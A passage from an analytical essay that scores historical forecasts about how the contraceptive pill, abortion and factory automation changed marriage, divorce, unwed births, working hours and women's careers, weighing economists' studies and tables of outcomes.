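|---|---|---|
| Pregnancies | 100 | 80 |
| Abortions | 0 | 20 |
| Couples who marry before the birth | 60 | 12 |
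| Births outside marriage | 40 | 48 |

Pregnancies fall by a fifth, and births fall from 100 to 60. But the share of the remaining expectant couples who marry drops from three in five to one in five, so births outside marriage rise from 40 to 48. Births outside marriage would have fallen if more than a third of those couples had married.

The rate of shotgun marriage actually fell more slowly, from 59% in the late 1960s to 42% in the early 1980s among white women and from 25% to 11% among Black women. The share of girls with sexual experience by 16 also rose, from 14% to 33% among white girls and from 35% to 50% among Black girls.

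Unmarried mothers also became less likely to give up their babies for adoption. In 1969, mothers who were still unmarried three years after the birth had kept 28% of their babies. By the late 1980s, the figure was 66%.

### How much the theory explains

Akerlof and Yellen estimate that the decline of shotgun marriage accounts for about 75% of the rise in unwed first births among white women between 1965 and 1990, and about 60% among Black women. These percentages measure how much smaller the rise would have been if pregnant women had kept marrying at the old rate, not how much of the decline in shotgun marriage was due to the pill. To link the pill to that decline, Akerlof and Yellen rely on timing, which they say fits "at least crudely".

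The timing fits abortion better than the pill as an explanation. The share of unmarried women using the pill when they first had sex rose from 6% to 15% in the early 1970s, then fell to 13%. As late as 1972, three-quarters of sexually active young single women rarely or never used contraception. Recorded abortions among unmarried women rose from 88,000 a year in the late 1960s to 561,000 in the early 1970s and 1.27 million in the early 1980s. Among Black women, shotgun marriage was already declining before these changes, with no clear break around 1970. Akerlof and Yellen suggest that rising welfare payments in the 1960s may be the reason.

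Japan fits the theory poorly. Abortion has been legal there for more than seventy years, but only about 2% of births are outside marriage, and in the 2000s roughly a quarter of first babies were conceived before their parents' wedding. New technology does not always weaken the custom of marrying a pregnant partner.

In 2017 the economist Saul Hoffman objected to a different part of the theory. In the original model, women differ only in how much worse off a pregnancy would leave them, and those who become single mothers wanted a baby anyway. The model also assumes that contraception and abortion are cheap and available to everyone. Opponents of contraception have therefore cited the paper to argue for restricting it, although its authors wrote that restrictions would be counterproductive.

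Hoffman assumed instead that no woman wants an unwed pregnancy, but that women differ in their moral objections to contraception and abortion, in whether they can afford them, or in how well they use them. Shotgun marriage still disappears in his version, but the remedy is cheaper and more reliable contraception. A couple relying on condoms has about an 18% chance of a pregnancy in a year, or about 63% over five years (1 − 0.82⁵). With an IUD the yearly risk is under 1%, but an IUD cost $600 to $800 when Hoffman was writing.

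Both versions predict the same births, so birth figures alone can't show which is right, but survey evidence favours Hoffman's. Kennes and Knowles (2015), in *Liberalization of Birth Control and the Unmarried Share of Births*, cite a finding that 88% of pregnancies among never-married women in 1987 were unintended, compared with 40% among married women. Akerlof and Yellen themselves noted that most unwed mothers said they had wanted the child, but "not at that time".

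### Rival causes and later tests

Welfare benefits fell in the 1970s and 1980s, when unwed births rose most, which counts against the popular explanation that welfare caused the rise. Another explanation is that men's job losses left women with fewer men worth marrying. Akerlof and Yellen cite one estimate that falling employment explains at most 20% of the decline in Black marriage rates between 1960 and 1980, and another that the shrinking pool of eligible men explains 3 to 4%. They were arguing for their own theory, so they had a reason to prefer low numbers. In *A Theory of Out-of-Wedlock Childbearing*, if women outnumber men and earn enough to raise children alone, low-income men can father children with several women and leave them with the costs.

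Kennes and Knowles think better birth control could explain most of the rise in unmarried births only if marriage also became less stable. Their model follows women through marriage, divorce and remarriage, because half of unmarried births are to women who already have children and about a quarter are to women who have been married before. When they started with the America of the early 1990s and made birth control much less effective, the unmarried share of births fell from 28% to 9%, which is about 70% of the actual change since 1960. When they started with the America of 1960 and made birth control freely available, the share rose only to 5%. Single motherhood left women so much worse off in 1960 that few single women would risk pregnancy even with better contraception. When they also made marriages as unstable as those of the 1990s, birth control could explain 97% of the rise.

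In the model, birth control accounts for nearly all of the rise or almost none of it, depending on what else has already changed. The model also takes the instability of marriage as given, so it can't be used to test whether the pill caused that instability too.

Two other studies compared states, and their results conflict. Beauchamp and Pakaluk (2014), in *The Paradox of the Pill*, compared seven states that lifted bans on selling contraceptives between 1961 and 1963 with states that did so later. They estimate that married women's access to the pill eventually raised the chance that a birth was outside marriage by 15 percentage points. This may be because unmarried women got the pill too. In 1964, 24% of women in the early states had used it before marrying, against 9% in states that still had bans. The effect was concentrated among Black women and women whose fathers hadn't finished high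 school. Giving minors access lowered unwed births in these groups, much as the optimists of 1960 had expected.

The 15-point estimate is less certain than the finding about who was affected. The Supreme Court struck down the ban on sales to married couples in 1965, so the early states had a head start of at most four years, which is short for measuring effects that took a decade to build up.

Myers (2017), in *The Power of Abortion Policy*, examined young women's access to the pill and to abortion together. She concludes that the pill contributed to the sexual revolution but found no sign that it substantially changed family formation. Instead, access to abortion allowed large numbers of women to delay marriage and motherhood. This explanation fits the timing better than the pill alone. The finding is also a serious problem for studies that credit the pill without accounting for abortion,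 because young women gained access to both at about the same time.

### The scores

The forecasts had no dates, so the table uses the twenty-year rule. Rock's 1954 forecast has no usable measure. Time's forecast cannot be scored because the population explosion the magazine hoped to see defused was still going on in 1987. The world then had 5 billion people, up from 3.5 billion.

India's population growth had slowed by a little more than half by 2023, so the Bombay doctor's forecast was partly right sixty years later, but sterilisation contributed far more to the slowdown than the pill. For births outside marriage, two simple forecasts would have been closer than the optimists' predictions. Assuming no change would have put the share at 5% in 1980, and extending the trend since 1940 would have put it at about 7%. The actual share was 18%.

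The cause score for unwed births is "disputed" because the pill may have prevented births to some unmarried women and made others less likely to marry.

| Forecast or explanation | Checked in | Outcome score | Rival that did as well | Cause score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pill brings happiness and security to families and mankind (Rock, 1954) | 1974 | Cannot be scored | None | Untested |
| The pill levels off India's population (doctor in Bombay, early 1960s) | Early 1980s | Miss | Both did better | Not supported |
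| The same | 2023 | Part hit | Neither | Not supported |
| If the pill defuses the population explosion, it goes far toward ending hunger (Time, 1967) | 1987 | Cannot be scored | None | Untested |
| The pill ends pregnancy among unmarried women (supporters, about 1960) | 1980 | Miss | Both did better | Disputed |
| The pill caused the fall in American births (later researchers) | 1960–1976 | Not a forecast | None | Disputed |
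| The pill and abortion raised unwed births by ending shotgun marriage (economists, 1996) | 1965–1990 | Not a forecast | None | Disputed |

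## Contraception, marriage, divorce and women's careers

The pill's supporters expected it to improve marriages as well as prevent pregnancies. Their highest hopes in 1960 included "a cure for divorce", according to the historian Elaine Tyler May's *Promises the Pill Could Never Keep* (2010). Others feared the pill would wreck marriage. Neither side said much about whether women would marry later and become lawyers and doctors, the question economists have since argued about most.

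### The forecasts

Optimists expected that couples who no longer feared an unwanted pregnancy would enjoy sex more, get on better and stay together. According to Winner, in *Book Notes*, some promoters imagined that marriages would improve so much that nobody would divorce. But Robert Kistner, a Harvard doctor and early advocate of the pill, warned in the *Ladies' Home Journal* that some husbands felt "enslaved" by it and might become impotent.

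The best-known gloomy forecast about the pill was a question in U.S. News & World Report, which asked in July 1966 whether giving it to all women of childbearing age could "lead to sexual anarchy", as PBS's *The Pill and the Sexual Revolution* recounts. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1968 that the pill's effect on society might be more devastating than the nuclear bomb's. A columnist quoted in Christianity Today's *Current Religious Thought* expected the old moralities to end up "pretty well shattered" unless people found new support for them. John Rock and Gregory Pincus, who developed the pill, replied that technology does not determine behaviour, which amounts to a forecast of no change.

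Pope Paul VI made the most careful of these forecasts in an encyclical, a letter setting out Church teaching, that upheld the Catholic ban on artificial birth control. In paragraph 17, Paul VI (1968), in *Humanae Vitae*, listed the consequences he feared:

- Contraception could make it much easier for husbands and wives to be unfaithful, and bring "a general lowering of moral standards".
- A man used to contraception may lose his reverence for a woman and treat her as "a mere instrument for the satisfaction of his own desires".
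- Governments may favour the methods they think most effective and even impose them on everyone.

He wrote "could" and "may", and he did not mention divorce, although people who credit him with foresight often add it to the list.

The anthropologist Margaret Mead wrote an essay for the Commission on the Year 2000, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences had set up to think about the future. In January 1968 an Ohio newspaper reported her as suggesting that new biological techniques might change relations between the sexes "by eliminating marriage and the family", according to Gizmodo's *Family Life to be Altered Greatly by 21st Century (1968)*. Her essay, in *Toward the Year 2000* (Mead, 1967), is much more cautious. She began by writing that nobody could predict the outcome, and then described several possibilities.

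Mead thought the American pattern of early marriage and children for every couple might become more entrenched and spread abroad. Alternatively, fear of overpopulation might lead rich countries to accept very small families and childless marriages, or to leave child-rearing to a minority of families while everyone else lived as individuals. In one version of that future, the exclusive couple "would lose its power" as the model for adult life; in another, it would survive and women would move into teaching, nursing and similar work. Mead also thought such changes might provoke a counter-revolution, perhaps a religious one, that would limit sexual freedom and push women back into the home. She came closest to a definite forecast when she remarked on the "ever mounting number" of homes with a mother, children and no father.

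Margaret Sanger, the birth control campaigner, and Katharine McCormick, the heiress who paid for much of the research, expected the pill to emancipate women. May presents them as the two people who understood it from the start, but she was writing fifty years after the pill's approval and knew what women had gone on to do. Sanger's own words are better evidence of what she expected. In a 1920 book she wrote that no woman could call herself free until she could choose whether to be a mother. According to Reason's *Geopolitics and the Pill*, she and McCormick mainly wanted to spare married women the drudgery of bearing and raising an unpredictable number of children, which is not the same as predicting that women would become judges.

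### Divorce

| United States | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 | About 2000 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorces per 1,000 married women | 9.2 | 14.9 | 22.6 | 18.8 | about 14.5 (2022) |
| Median age of women at first marriage | 20.3 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 25.1 | 28.6 (2024) |
| Women's share of lawyers and judges | about 3% | 5% | 14% | 29% (1998) | about 40% |
| Women's share of physicians | about 7% | 9% | 14% | 27% (1998) | about 40% |

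The promoters were badly wrong about divorce. The annual rate more than doubled in twenty years, and though it has since fallen, it remains well above its 1960 level.

It's less clear whether the pill had anything to do with the rise in divorce. Divorce started climbing in 1962, two years after the pill came out, when most of its users were married. *The Power of the Pill* (Goldin and Katz, 2000) reports that married women's use peaked around 1967. The divorce rate was then only about 11, so most of the rise came after wives had begun giving up the pill. A delayed effect is possible, because a couple who put off a baby in 1965 might have found it easier to separate in 1972. But the studies that compare states look at young single women's access to the pill, and none tests whether the pill made married couples' lives better or worse.

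The pill may have prevented some divorces, though not in the way its promoters expected. Ananat and Hungerman found that children born after young single women got access to the pill were eventually less likely to have a divorced mother. Couples who marry very young divorce more often, and in 1960 half of all brides were 20 or younger. A book excerpt published by Bunk, a history website, attributes the divorce boom partly to this generation, who had settled for mediocre marriages because adult life seemed to require being married. People now marry less often, and their marriages last longer.

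Divorce rates in the 1960s and 1970s also look less strange in a longer series. The rate was about 4 per 1,000 married women in 1900 and 9 in 1960. Adding the same rise again gives about 14 for 2020, close to the actual rate. That may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to ask why divorce rose well above its trend and then returned to it, as well as why it rose.

### Morals

Sex before marriage became far more common. *The Wife's Protector* (Greenwood, Guner and Kopecky, 2019) reports that 8% of American women born around 1900 had had premarital sex by age 20, compared with 76% of those born between 1978 and 1988. Whether this amounts to "sexual anarchy" is a matter of judgment, so the U.S. News question has no score.

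May doubts that the pill was the cause. In an interview for RH Reality Check's *The Pill and the Fertility Control Revolution* (2010), she argued that single women would have had to take it in huge numbers during the 1960s and early 1970s for that to be true, and they didn't. The pill appealed mainly to women who were already having sex. Most historians agree with her, according to PBS. But Goldin and Katz found that teenage sex began to increase with women born after 1947, who were also among the first to get the pill while single. Both sides could be partly right if the pill sped up a change that had already begun.

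Predictions about infidelity are much harder to check. No representative American survey covered it before the pill, and Alfred Kinsey's 1953 figure, that about a quarter of wives had been unfaithful by 40, came from volunteers. The General Social Survey, a national survey run from the University of Chicago, has included a question about it since 1991. Roughly a fifth of men and a little over a tenth of women who have ever married admit to an affair, with no large change over three decades. We can't tell whether the rate rose between 1968 and 1988.

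The same survey has asked about attitudes since the early 1970s. The share of Americans who thought extramarital sex was always wrong rose from about 70% in 1973 to about 80% in 2000. The share who saw nothing wrong with premarital sex roughly doubled, from just over a quarter to well over half in recent years. By Paul VI's standards, morals declined on premarital sex but not on adultery, at least judging by what people told interviewers.

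His warning about respect for women has no good measure either, and the verdict would depend on the stand-in chosen. Two possible stand-ins point in opposite directions, and neither measures how husbands treated their wives. The rate of rapes recorded by police more than doubled between 1968 and 1988, partly because more women reported them. Over about the same period, the share of Americans willing to vote for a woman as president rose from a little over half to about four in five.

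Paul VI's warning about governments proved the most accurate. India carried out mass sterilisations in 1976–77, and from 1980 China enforced its one-child policy with compulsory IUDs and sterilisations. Officials did this because they feared population growth, which Paul VI had said would tempt governments. They relied mostly on operations and IUDs rather than the pill, but his letter covered every artificial method.

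Several of the possibilities Mead listed came true, but they can't be scored as a forecast because some contradict others. Rich countries ended up with smaller families and more childless women. Iran's 1979 revolution looks a lot like her counter-revolution, since the new government lowered the legal age of marriage for girls and made women cover their hair. But the exclusive couple is still the usual model for adult life. Only her remark about fatherless homes is precise enough to check. The share of American children living with only their mother rose from about 11% in the late 1960s to 22% in 2000.

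### Did the pill let women marry later and build careers?

Before about 1970, a woman who wanted to be a doctor faced a stark choice, according to the economist Lawrence Katz in Harvard Magazine's *Prosperity and the Pill* (2001). She could stay celibate through years of training and then look for a husband among the few men left, or marry young and probably give up the career. Katz and Claudia Goldin argue that the pill removed this dilemma.

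"The Power of the Pill", a 2002 paper by Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, describes two ways the pill could help women pursue careers. The direct effect was that a woman on the pill could delay marriage without giving up sex, and with little risk of pregnancy. The second was a social multiplier. If more people delay marriage, a woman who finishes law school at 25 has more single men to choose from, even if she never takes the pill herself.

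A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how the two combine. Suppose a career is worth 3 to a woman and her future husband, and before the pill the burden of waiting to marry is 9, so everyone marries young. The pill cuts that burden to 2 for six women in ten, who now wait. For the other four it falls only to 5, still more than the career is worth. But if six in ten people are still single, someone who waits also has a 60% chance of finding an ideal partner. If that partner is worth 5, the chance is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3. Waiting is now worth 3 + 3 = 6, more than the burden of 5, so the other four wait too.

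In their model, some women who don't want a career end up with worse matches than they otherwise would have, because men now find women with good career prospects more attractive.

To test the theory, Goldin and Katz used differences in state law that gave women access to the pill at different times for reasons unrelated to their ambitions. Doctors generally could not prescribe the pill to an unmarried woman under the age of majority without her parents' consent, and in most states that age was 21. Some women tried to get around this by pretending to be engaged or to have irregular periods. Then the Vietnam War made it awkward to draft men who were too young to vote, and states lowered the age of majority to 18. Others let "mature minors" decide about their own treatment. By Goldin and Katz's count, an 18-year-old could legally get the pill in 9 states in 1969, 30 by 1971 and nearly all by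 1974. Only 12 of the colleges that answered a 1966 survey would prescribe it to unmarried students, but by 1973 about 42% of undergraduates could get family planning services on campus.

Their evidence gets weaker further along the causal chain.

In 1971, unmarried college women in the states with the most lenient rules on access to the pill were 40 to 45% more likely to use it than those in other states. The lenient states were often richer, and the result weakens after adjusting for income.

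Goldin and Katz used difference-in-differences to compare states that gave early access to the pill with states that gave it later. Among women who finished college, early access lowered the chance of marrying before 23 by about 2 percentage points. The share who did so fell by 20 points, from 47.0% of those born in the 1940s to 26.8% of those born in 1955–57, so the laws account for about a tenth of the drop. Goldin and Katz expected a low estimate, because women in every state were getting the pill more easily by then and their measure of the laws was crude. That explanation is reasonable, but the case that the pill caused the other nine-tenths of the drop rests on timing.

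**From later marriage to careers.** Here the evidence is only timing, though it is striking. In the 1960s about 4 women started law school for every 100 men, and by 1980 there were 57. The number of women per 100 men rose from 10 to 42 in medicine, from 1 to 24 in dentistry and from 3 to 39 in business. All four ratios turned upwards around 1970, just as the first women to have had the pill at college were graduating.

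Feminism also revived around 1970, and complaints of sex discrimination to the federal employment commission rose from about 3,150 in 1970 to 29,450 in 1976. In 1972 Congress banned sex discrimination in schools that took federal money. Goldin and Katz answer that medical schools had long admitted women and men at almost the same rate, so the increase in women students came from more women applying. This counts against the idea that the schools just became more willing to admit women, but women who expected to be unwelcome may not have applied before. Goldin and Katz also argue, rightly, that demand for women lawyers can't explain why single women began having sex earlier, but feminism might explain both.

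Beauchamp (2020), in *Humanae Vitae at Fifty Years and the Economics of the Pill*, notes that the share of young women who expected to be working at 35 rose from 30% in 1968 to 85% in 1985. In a passage he quotes, Goldin herself gives rising divorce as one reason for the change. A young woman who had watched other marriages end had good cause to want her own income. On that account, divorce helped to produce women's careers, whether or not the pill did too.

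### The dates of the laws, and abortion

Caitlin Myers checked the statutes, court rulings and attorney general opinions and concluded that earlier researchers had many of the dates of legal access wrong. By her dates, an 18-year-old could get contraception in 15 states by the end of 1969, not 9. Such errors put women who had access into the comparison group counted as lacking it, which blurs any real effect and can create a false one.

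Abortion was the other problem, because a handful of states legalised it around 1970 and the Supreme Court did so for the rest in 1973, just as young women were getting the pill. Analysing the two together, with the corrected dates, Myers found that abortion delayed marriage and the pill did not. She estimates that where young women could get an abortion easily, first marriages before age 19 fell by 19%, first births by 34% and shotgun marriages by 63%.

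Abortion seems to have delayed marriage mainly by preventing weddings prompted by pregnancy. *Power of the pill or power of abortion?*, her 2012 working version, reports that legalising abortion cut the share of women marrying before 19 by 4.1 percentage points, and by 5.5 points where minors could consent. The fall in shotgun marriages was about as large as the fall in all marriages. The pill might have done the same if more young women hadn't started having sex once they could get it. If the pill halves the risk of pregnancy but twice as many young women have sex, the number of pregnant teenagers stays the same.

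Myers's result seriously weakens the state comparison behind the 2-point estimate, but it doesn't refute Goldin and Katz's theory. Her largest effects are on marriages before age 19, and few women who went on to law school would have married that young. Goldin and Katz were interested in students who put off marriage from age 22 to 27. For those students, a pregnancy may have mattered less than the number of men who were still single.

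Deneault (2024), in *Power of the Pill?*, used Myers's dates and census surveys of women born up to 1958 to study education. With the standard method, she estimated that access at 18 raised the share of women finishing college by about half a percentage point, or 2% of the average, close to what earlier researchers had found. The gain disappeared when she used newer methods.

The older method gives wrong estimates when places get a technology at different times and its effect grows over time. Suppose a law raises the share of women with degrees in every state, by 1 point at first and by 3 points in the end. State A passes it in 1965 and state B in 1972. Between 1971 and 1975, the share rises by 1 point in B and by 2 points in A, where the law's effect is still growing. Subtracting A's rise from B's gives an estimated effect of −1 point in B, although the law raised the share in both states.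 The newer methods compare B only with states that have not yet passed the law.

Deneault also found no consistent shift among women towards subjects that men had dominated, such as engineering and economics. Men's choices of subject changed at about the same time as women's, so the cause may have had little to do with pregnancy. Her results cast doubt on the abortion explanation too, because states that legalised abortion early already had different education trends before legalisation, and comparing them with other states may mislead. Myers's marriage estimates don't necessarily have the same fault, since marriage trends may have been different.

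She doesn't claim that the pill had no effect, since the newer methods are imprecise and could miss a small one. Early access also gave women only a few extra years, because anyone could get the pill legally at 21. If researchers can't agree on what the law allowed, students at the time may not have known either. Finishing college also differs from entering law school, and nobody has yet used the newer methods to study entry into the professions.

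Greenwood, Guner and Kopecky built a model of single life over the twentieth century. In each period a single person may meet a partner, and the pair choose between marriage, an affair and a chaste relationship. An affair risks pregnancy, but that risk falls as contraception improves, so people turn down so-so partners and keep looking. They marry later, and fewer marry at all. The model is a reasonably good fit to the rise in the share of women aged 18 to 30 who had never married, from 48% in 1900 to 77% in 2015.

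This shows that better contraception could explain the change, but not that it did, because the economists chose the model's settings to match 1900 and 2000. The model leaves out divorce, so it can't be used to check the promoters' forecast. It also skips the middle of the century, which the theory has the most trouble explaining. Condoms and diaphragms improved between 1900 and the 1950s, but the median age of brides fell from about 22 to 20 and did not return to its 1900 level until about 1980.

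### Was the encyclical borne out?

Andrew Beauchamp, an economist who has also studied the pill's effect on unwed births, thinks research has largely confirmed Paul VI's fears. He takes "a general lowering of moral standards" to include fathers who don't marry, support or live with the mothers of their children. The share of men aged 25 to 34 who headed a household with children fell from 66% in 1968 to 40% in 1993, and unmarried men commit more crimes, take more drugs and die younger. He argues that the pill let men promise less in return for sex. Women with good prospects got most of the benefit, while poorer women more often became single mothers. In 1995 about 12% of poorer single women on the pill became pregnant, compared with 7% of better-off ones.

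He also uses Myers as support. If the pill mainly increased sex outside marriage, and abortion was needed to delay births, then the pill did roughly what the Pope predicted and little of what its defenders say it did for women.

This case is stronger than Paul VI's critics usually allow. In 1960 the optimists expected fewer divorces and fewer unwed pregnancies, and Paul VI was right to doubt that easier contraception would leave sexual behaviour unchanged. But Beauchamp himself says that the pill "has coincided" with these changes, and so did many other things. He also notes that the divorce rate began rising in 1962. His study with Catherine Pakaluk, which has a comparison group, supports a link between the pill and unwed births, but they found little evidence that the collapse of shotgun marriage explained it. Nobody has such a comparison for infidelity.

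Japan approved the pill as a contraceptive only in 1999, but divorces there rose from 0.7 per 1,000 people in 1960 to 1.2 in 1980 and 2.3 in 2002, and women married later and later. So divorce can rise and marriage can come later without the pill. A defender of the encyclical could fairly reply that Japanese couples used condoms and abortion, which Paul VI also condemned. But that makes the claim harder to test, because every rich country had some form of modern birth control, leaving none without it for comparison.

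### The scores

The table applies the twenty-year rule to every forecast except Mead's, which was about the year 2000. "Emancipation" has no direct measure, so a stand-in is needed. Women's share of new law students is a generous one, since it rose from about 4% in the 1960s to 36% in 1980. For divorce, both simple forecasts were more accurate than the promoters'. Assuming no change gives a 1980 rate of 9.2, and extending the trend since 1940 gives just under 10. The actual rate was 22.6.

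The newspaper version of Mead's essay should stay out of any tally because she did not write it.

| Forecast or explanation | Checked in | Outcome score | Rival that did as well | Cause score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pill lowers the divorce rate (promoters, about 1960) | 1980 | Miss | Both did better | Untested |
| The pill may bring "sexual anarchy" (U.S. News, 1966) | 1986 | Cannot be scored | None | Disputed |
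| Contraception leads to more infidelity (Paul VI, 1968) | 1988 | Cannot be scored | None | Untested |
| Men lose respect for women (Paul VI, 1968) | 1988 | Cannot be scored | None | Untested |
| Governments impose contraception (Paul VI, 1968) | 1988 | Hit | Neither | Disputed |
| The number of fatherless homes keeps growing (Mead, 1967) | 2000 | Hit | Trend | Disputed |
| New techniques eliminate marriage and the family (newspaper version of Mead, 1968) | 2000 | Miss | Both did better | Untested |
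| The pill emancipates women, read as entry to the professions (Sanger and McCormick, 1950s) | 1980 | Hit, on a stand-in measure | Neither | Disputed |
| The pill made women marry later and enter the professions (economists, 2000) | 1970–1980 | Not a forecast | None | Disputed |

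## Factory automation and the family

Factory machines affect families less directly than contraceptives do. They change who has a paid job, what it pays and how many hours it takes, and families then respond. In the 1830s and 1840s, reformers feared that machines would take wives out of the home. Between 1930 and the late 1960s, some economists and futurists expected machines to give everyone more time at home. Since the 1980s the main worry has been that men who lose factory work will be less likely to marry.

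### Wives in the mills

In 1844 Lord Ashley, who was campaigning to limit working hours, told the House of Commons that British textile mills had employed 419,590 people in 1839. Only 96,599 were men aged 18 or over, and 242,296 were women and girls. Friedrich Engels, a German mill owner's son who had worked in Manchester, used these figures in *Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845) to argue that machinery was destroying the working-class family.

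He argued that steam power did the heavy work and left mostly the tying of broken threads, which took nimble fingers, so employers hired women and children for a half or two-thirds of a man's wage. Wives were then away for twelve or thirteen hours a day, and nobody looked after the children properly. He concluded that a wife's job "dissolves the family utterly and of necessity".

Sometimes, he thought, it reversed the roles of husband and wife instead. He retold the story of Jack, a man in St Helens who had been out of work for more than three years. A friend found him in a damp cellar, mending his wife's stockings while she was at the mill, and Jack wept with shame.

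The figures Engels cited suggest that families like Jack's were uncommon. They came from a manufacturer who counted the married women in 412 Lancashire mills and asked what their husbands did.

| Husbands of 10,721 married mill workers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worked in a mill | 5,314 | 50% |
| Had other work | 3,927 | 37% |
| Unemployed | 821 | 8% |
| Not known | 659 | 6% |

Engels gave the figures in a footnote and concluded that two or three men per mill were living on their wives' earnings. That is about right, but these men were a small minority, since each mill employed 26 married women on average. The figures do support his other worry, about child care, because both parents had jobs in 86% of these families and someone else had to mind the children.

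Engels also thought machines were driving men out of the mills. He cited a report by James Leach, a former mill worker, that 35 mills employed 1,083 fewer spinners in 1841 than in 1829, although they had 99,429 more spindles. But those figures cover only spinners. In the factory inspectors' returns, adult men made up about a quarter of all cotton workers in both the late 1830s and the 1890s.

As evidence that factory work led to the neglect of children, Engels compared fatal accidents in two towns of similar size. Manchester had 215 in nine months, and Liverpool, which had few factories, had 146 in a year. Manchester's rate was about twice as high, but he didn't say how many of the dead were children, or how many had mothers in the mills.

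Reformers wanted wives to leave the mills and go home. Dr Hawkins, who reported on Lancashire for the official factory inquiry of 1833, hoped for a time when mills would rarely employ married women. Engels instead argued that if it was inhuman for a wife to rule her husband because she earned the money, the husband's rule over his wife must have been inhuman too.

Four decades later, in *Origins of the Family, Private Property, and the State* (1884), Engels was more hopeful. He wrote that factory work had removed the basis for male supremacy in workers' households, though some brutality towards women perhaps remained. He thought women's liberation required bringing all women into industry, and he expected housekeeping and child care to become public services after a revolution. His forecast about public services, like Bebel's about shared kitchens, depended on a revolution that Britain never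 had.

Machines didn't draw wives into paid work across the country. The census of England and Wales recorded an occupation for about a quarter of wives in 1851 and about a tenth in 1911. Part of the fall is because later censuses left out many wives who helped in a family shop or farm, but there is no sign of a rise. The forecast was more accurate in weaving towns such as Blackburn and Burnley, where about four wives in ten had jobs in 1911.

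Engels had generalised from textiles, but the industries that grew fastest afterwards, such as coal, iron, engineering and the railways, hired mostly men. Men's wages also rose, so more families could live on one wage. Laws limited women's hours in factories, and many unions campaigned for a wage that would let a man keep his wife at home. Dr Hawkins's hope came true in most of England, though better machines contributed little.

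The family didn't dissolve, at least by the available measures. The share of births outside marriage in England and Wales fell from about 7% in 1845 to about 6% in 1865 and about 4% in 1900, and the marriage rate hardly changed between 1845 and 1865. These are crude measures of what Engels meant, which was that parents and children were becoming strangers. But the historian Michael Anderson found that in the mill town of Preston in 1851, 23% of households included relatives beyond the parents and children, about twice the usual share in earlier English villages. Some of those relatives looked after the babies. Wives' mill work probably did reduce family size, since by 1911 textile workers had fewer children than most other manual workers.

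### The fifteen-hour week

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes published "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", an essay about life a hundred years later. He expected living standards in the advanced countries to be four to eight times higher by then, and thought a fifteen-hour week would be enough. He feared that so much free time would lead everyone to have nervous breakdowns, as he said was already happening to wealthy wives who had lost their traditional tasks.

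In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener described a plausible but not certain future in which Americans would work about 1,100 hours a year. They would work 7.5 hours a day, four days a week, and take 13 weeks of holiday. After subtracting ten public holidays, that schedule gives 146 working days, or 1,095 hours.

| Hours worked | When forecast | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
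| Full-time week, Britain | 47 (1929) | 15 (2030) | about 37 (2024) |
| Average working year, United States | about 1,900 (late 1960s) | 1,100 (2000) | about 1,830 (2000) |

Keynes was right that incomes would grow, and British output per person is already more than four times its 1930 level. But he misjudged what people would do with the gain. Suppose pay per hour rises fivefold. Someone who cuts the week from 47 hours to 15 can buy 60% more than before (5 × 15 = 75, against 47), while someone who cuts it only to 37 can buy nearly four times as much (5 × 37 = 185). Most people ended up close to the second case, though employers made part of that choice by setting the hours.

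Full-time hours are a fairer test of Keynes's forecast than the average for all workers, because many part-time workers are mothers, and few married women had jobs in 1930. With part-time workers included, the average British worker now does about 32 hours a week, so hours have fallen almost half as far as he forecast. Full-time hours would have to fall by more than half in the four years left before his date, so the score table lists the forecast as a miss.

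Extending the past trend in working hours would have given a closer forecast than Keynes's, but it would still have been too low. The economists Michael Huberman and Chris Minns estimate that the full-time British week fell from about 57 hours in 1870 to 47 in 1929. At that pace, it would have reached about 31 hours by 2024, six fewer than the actual figure.

These figures are for individual workers, but a family's time also depends on how many of its members have jobs. According to the sociologists Jerry Jacobs and Kathleen Gerson, the average American married couple's paid work rose from about 53 hours a week in 1970 to about 63 in 2000, because more wives had jobs. A forecast that families would have more time would have got the direction wrong, although parents still spent more time on child care.

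Some of the free time came in old age, after most people had finished raising children. The share of American men over 65 who had a job or were looking for one fell from more than half in 1930 to less than a fifth in 2000.

Machines alone can't explain the length of the working year. Americans now average about 1,800 working hours a year and Germans about 1,340, though both countries have much the same technology. The difference comes from part-time work, holidays, taxes, unions and law, and economists disagree about how much each matters.

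### Why men's jobs might matter for marriage

The best-known account of factory jobs and marriage explains a change that had already happened. The sociologist William Julius Wilson argued in 1987 that Black Americans in poor city neighbourhoods were marrying less because factory work had disappeared, leaving fewer men with a steady income. A woman who became pregnant might then see little reason to marry the father.

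The economist Gary Becker thought that couples gain from marriage partly because one partner can specialise in earning and the other in the home, and that this gain is larger when one earns much more than the other. Unlike Wilson's theory, which is about how much the man earns, Becker's is about the man's pay relative to the woman's.

If a man earning $30,000 and a woman earning $20,000 both lose a fifth of their pay, Wilson's theory predicts fewer marriages because the man now earns only $24,000. Becker's predicts little change because the man still earns one and a half times as much as the woman. If only the man's pay falls, both theories predict fewer marriages. Most real shocks to factory work have cut men's pay by more than women's, so they can't show which theory is right.

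### Robots

*Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* (Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, 2021) provides the best evidence on automation itself. It covers industrial robots, the programmable machines that weld, paint and assemble, in 741 American local labour markets between 2005 and 2016.

Nobody publishes the number of robots in each area, so the researchers estimated it. They multiplied each industry's share of the area's workers in 1990 by the number of robots per 1,000 workers in that industry nationally, then added up the results. If carmakers add 30 robots per 1,000 workers, an area where 20% of workers make cars has an estimated gain of 0.2 × 30 = 6 robots per 1,000 workers, and an area where 2% do has a gain of 0.6.

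They then compared how family life changed in more and less exposed areas, allowing two years for families to react. This is a difference-in-differences design that uses degrees of exposure instead of an early and a late group.

One problem is that American firms buy more robots when business is good, and good times may affect marriage too. So the researchers used only the part of American robot growth that they could predict from robot growth in the same industries in nine European countries. A boom in Michigan shouldn't affect how many robots a German factory buys, but better and cheaper robots will appeal to factories in both places.

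The table shows the estimated effect of 1.9 more robots per 1,000 workers. The national average rose by 1.1 over the period, from 1.3 to 2.4 robots per 1,000 workers.

| People aged 16–50 | Average level | Effect of 1.9 more robots | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's income | $28,320 | −5.8% | Yes |
| Women's income | $18,250 | −1.6% | No |
| Men's income relative to women's | 1.57 times | −4.2% | Yes |
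| Men with a job | 70% | +3.2 points | Yes |
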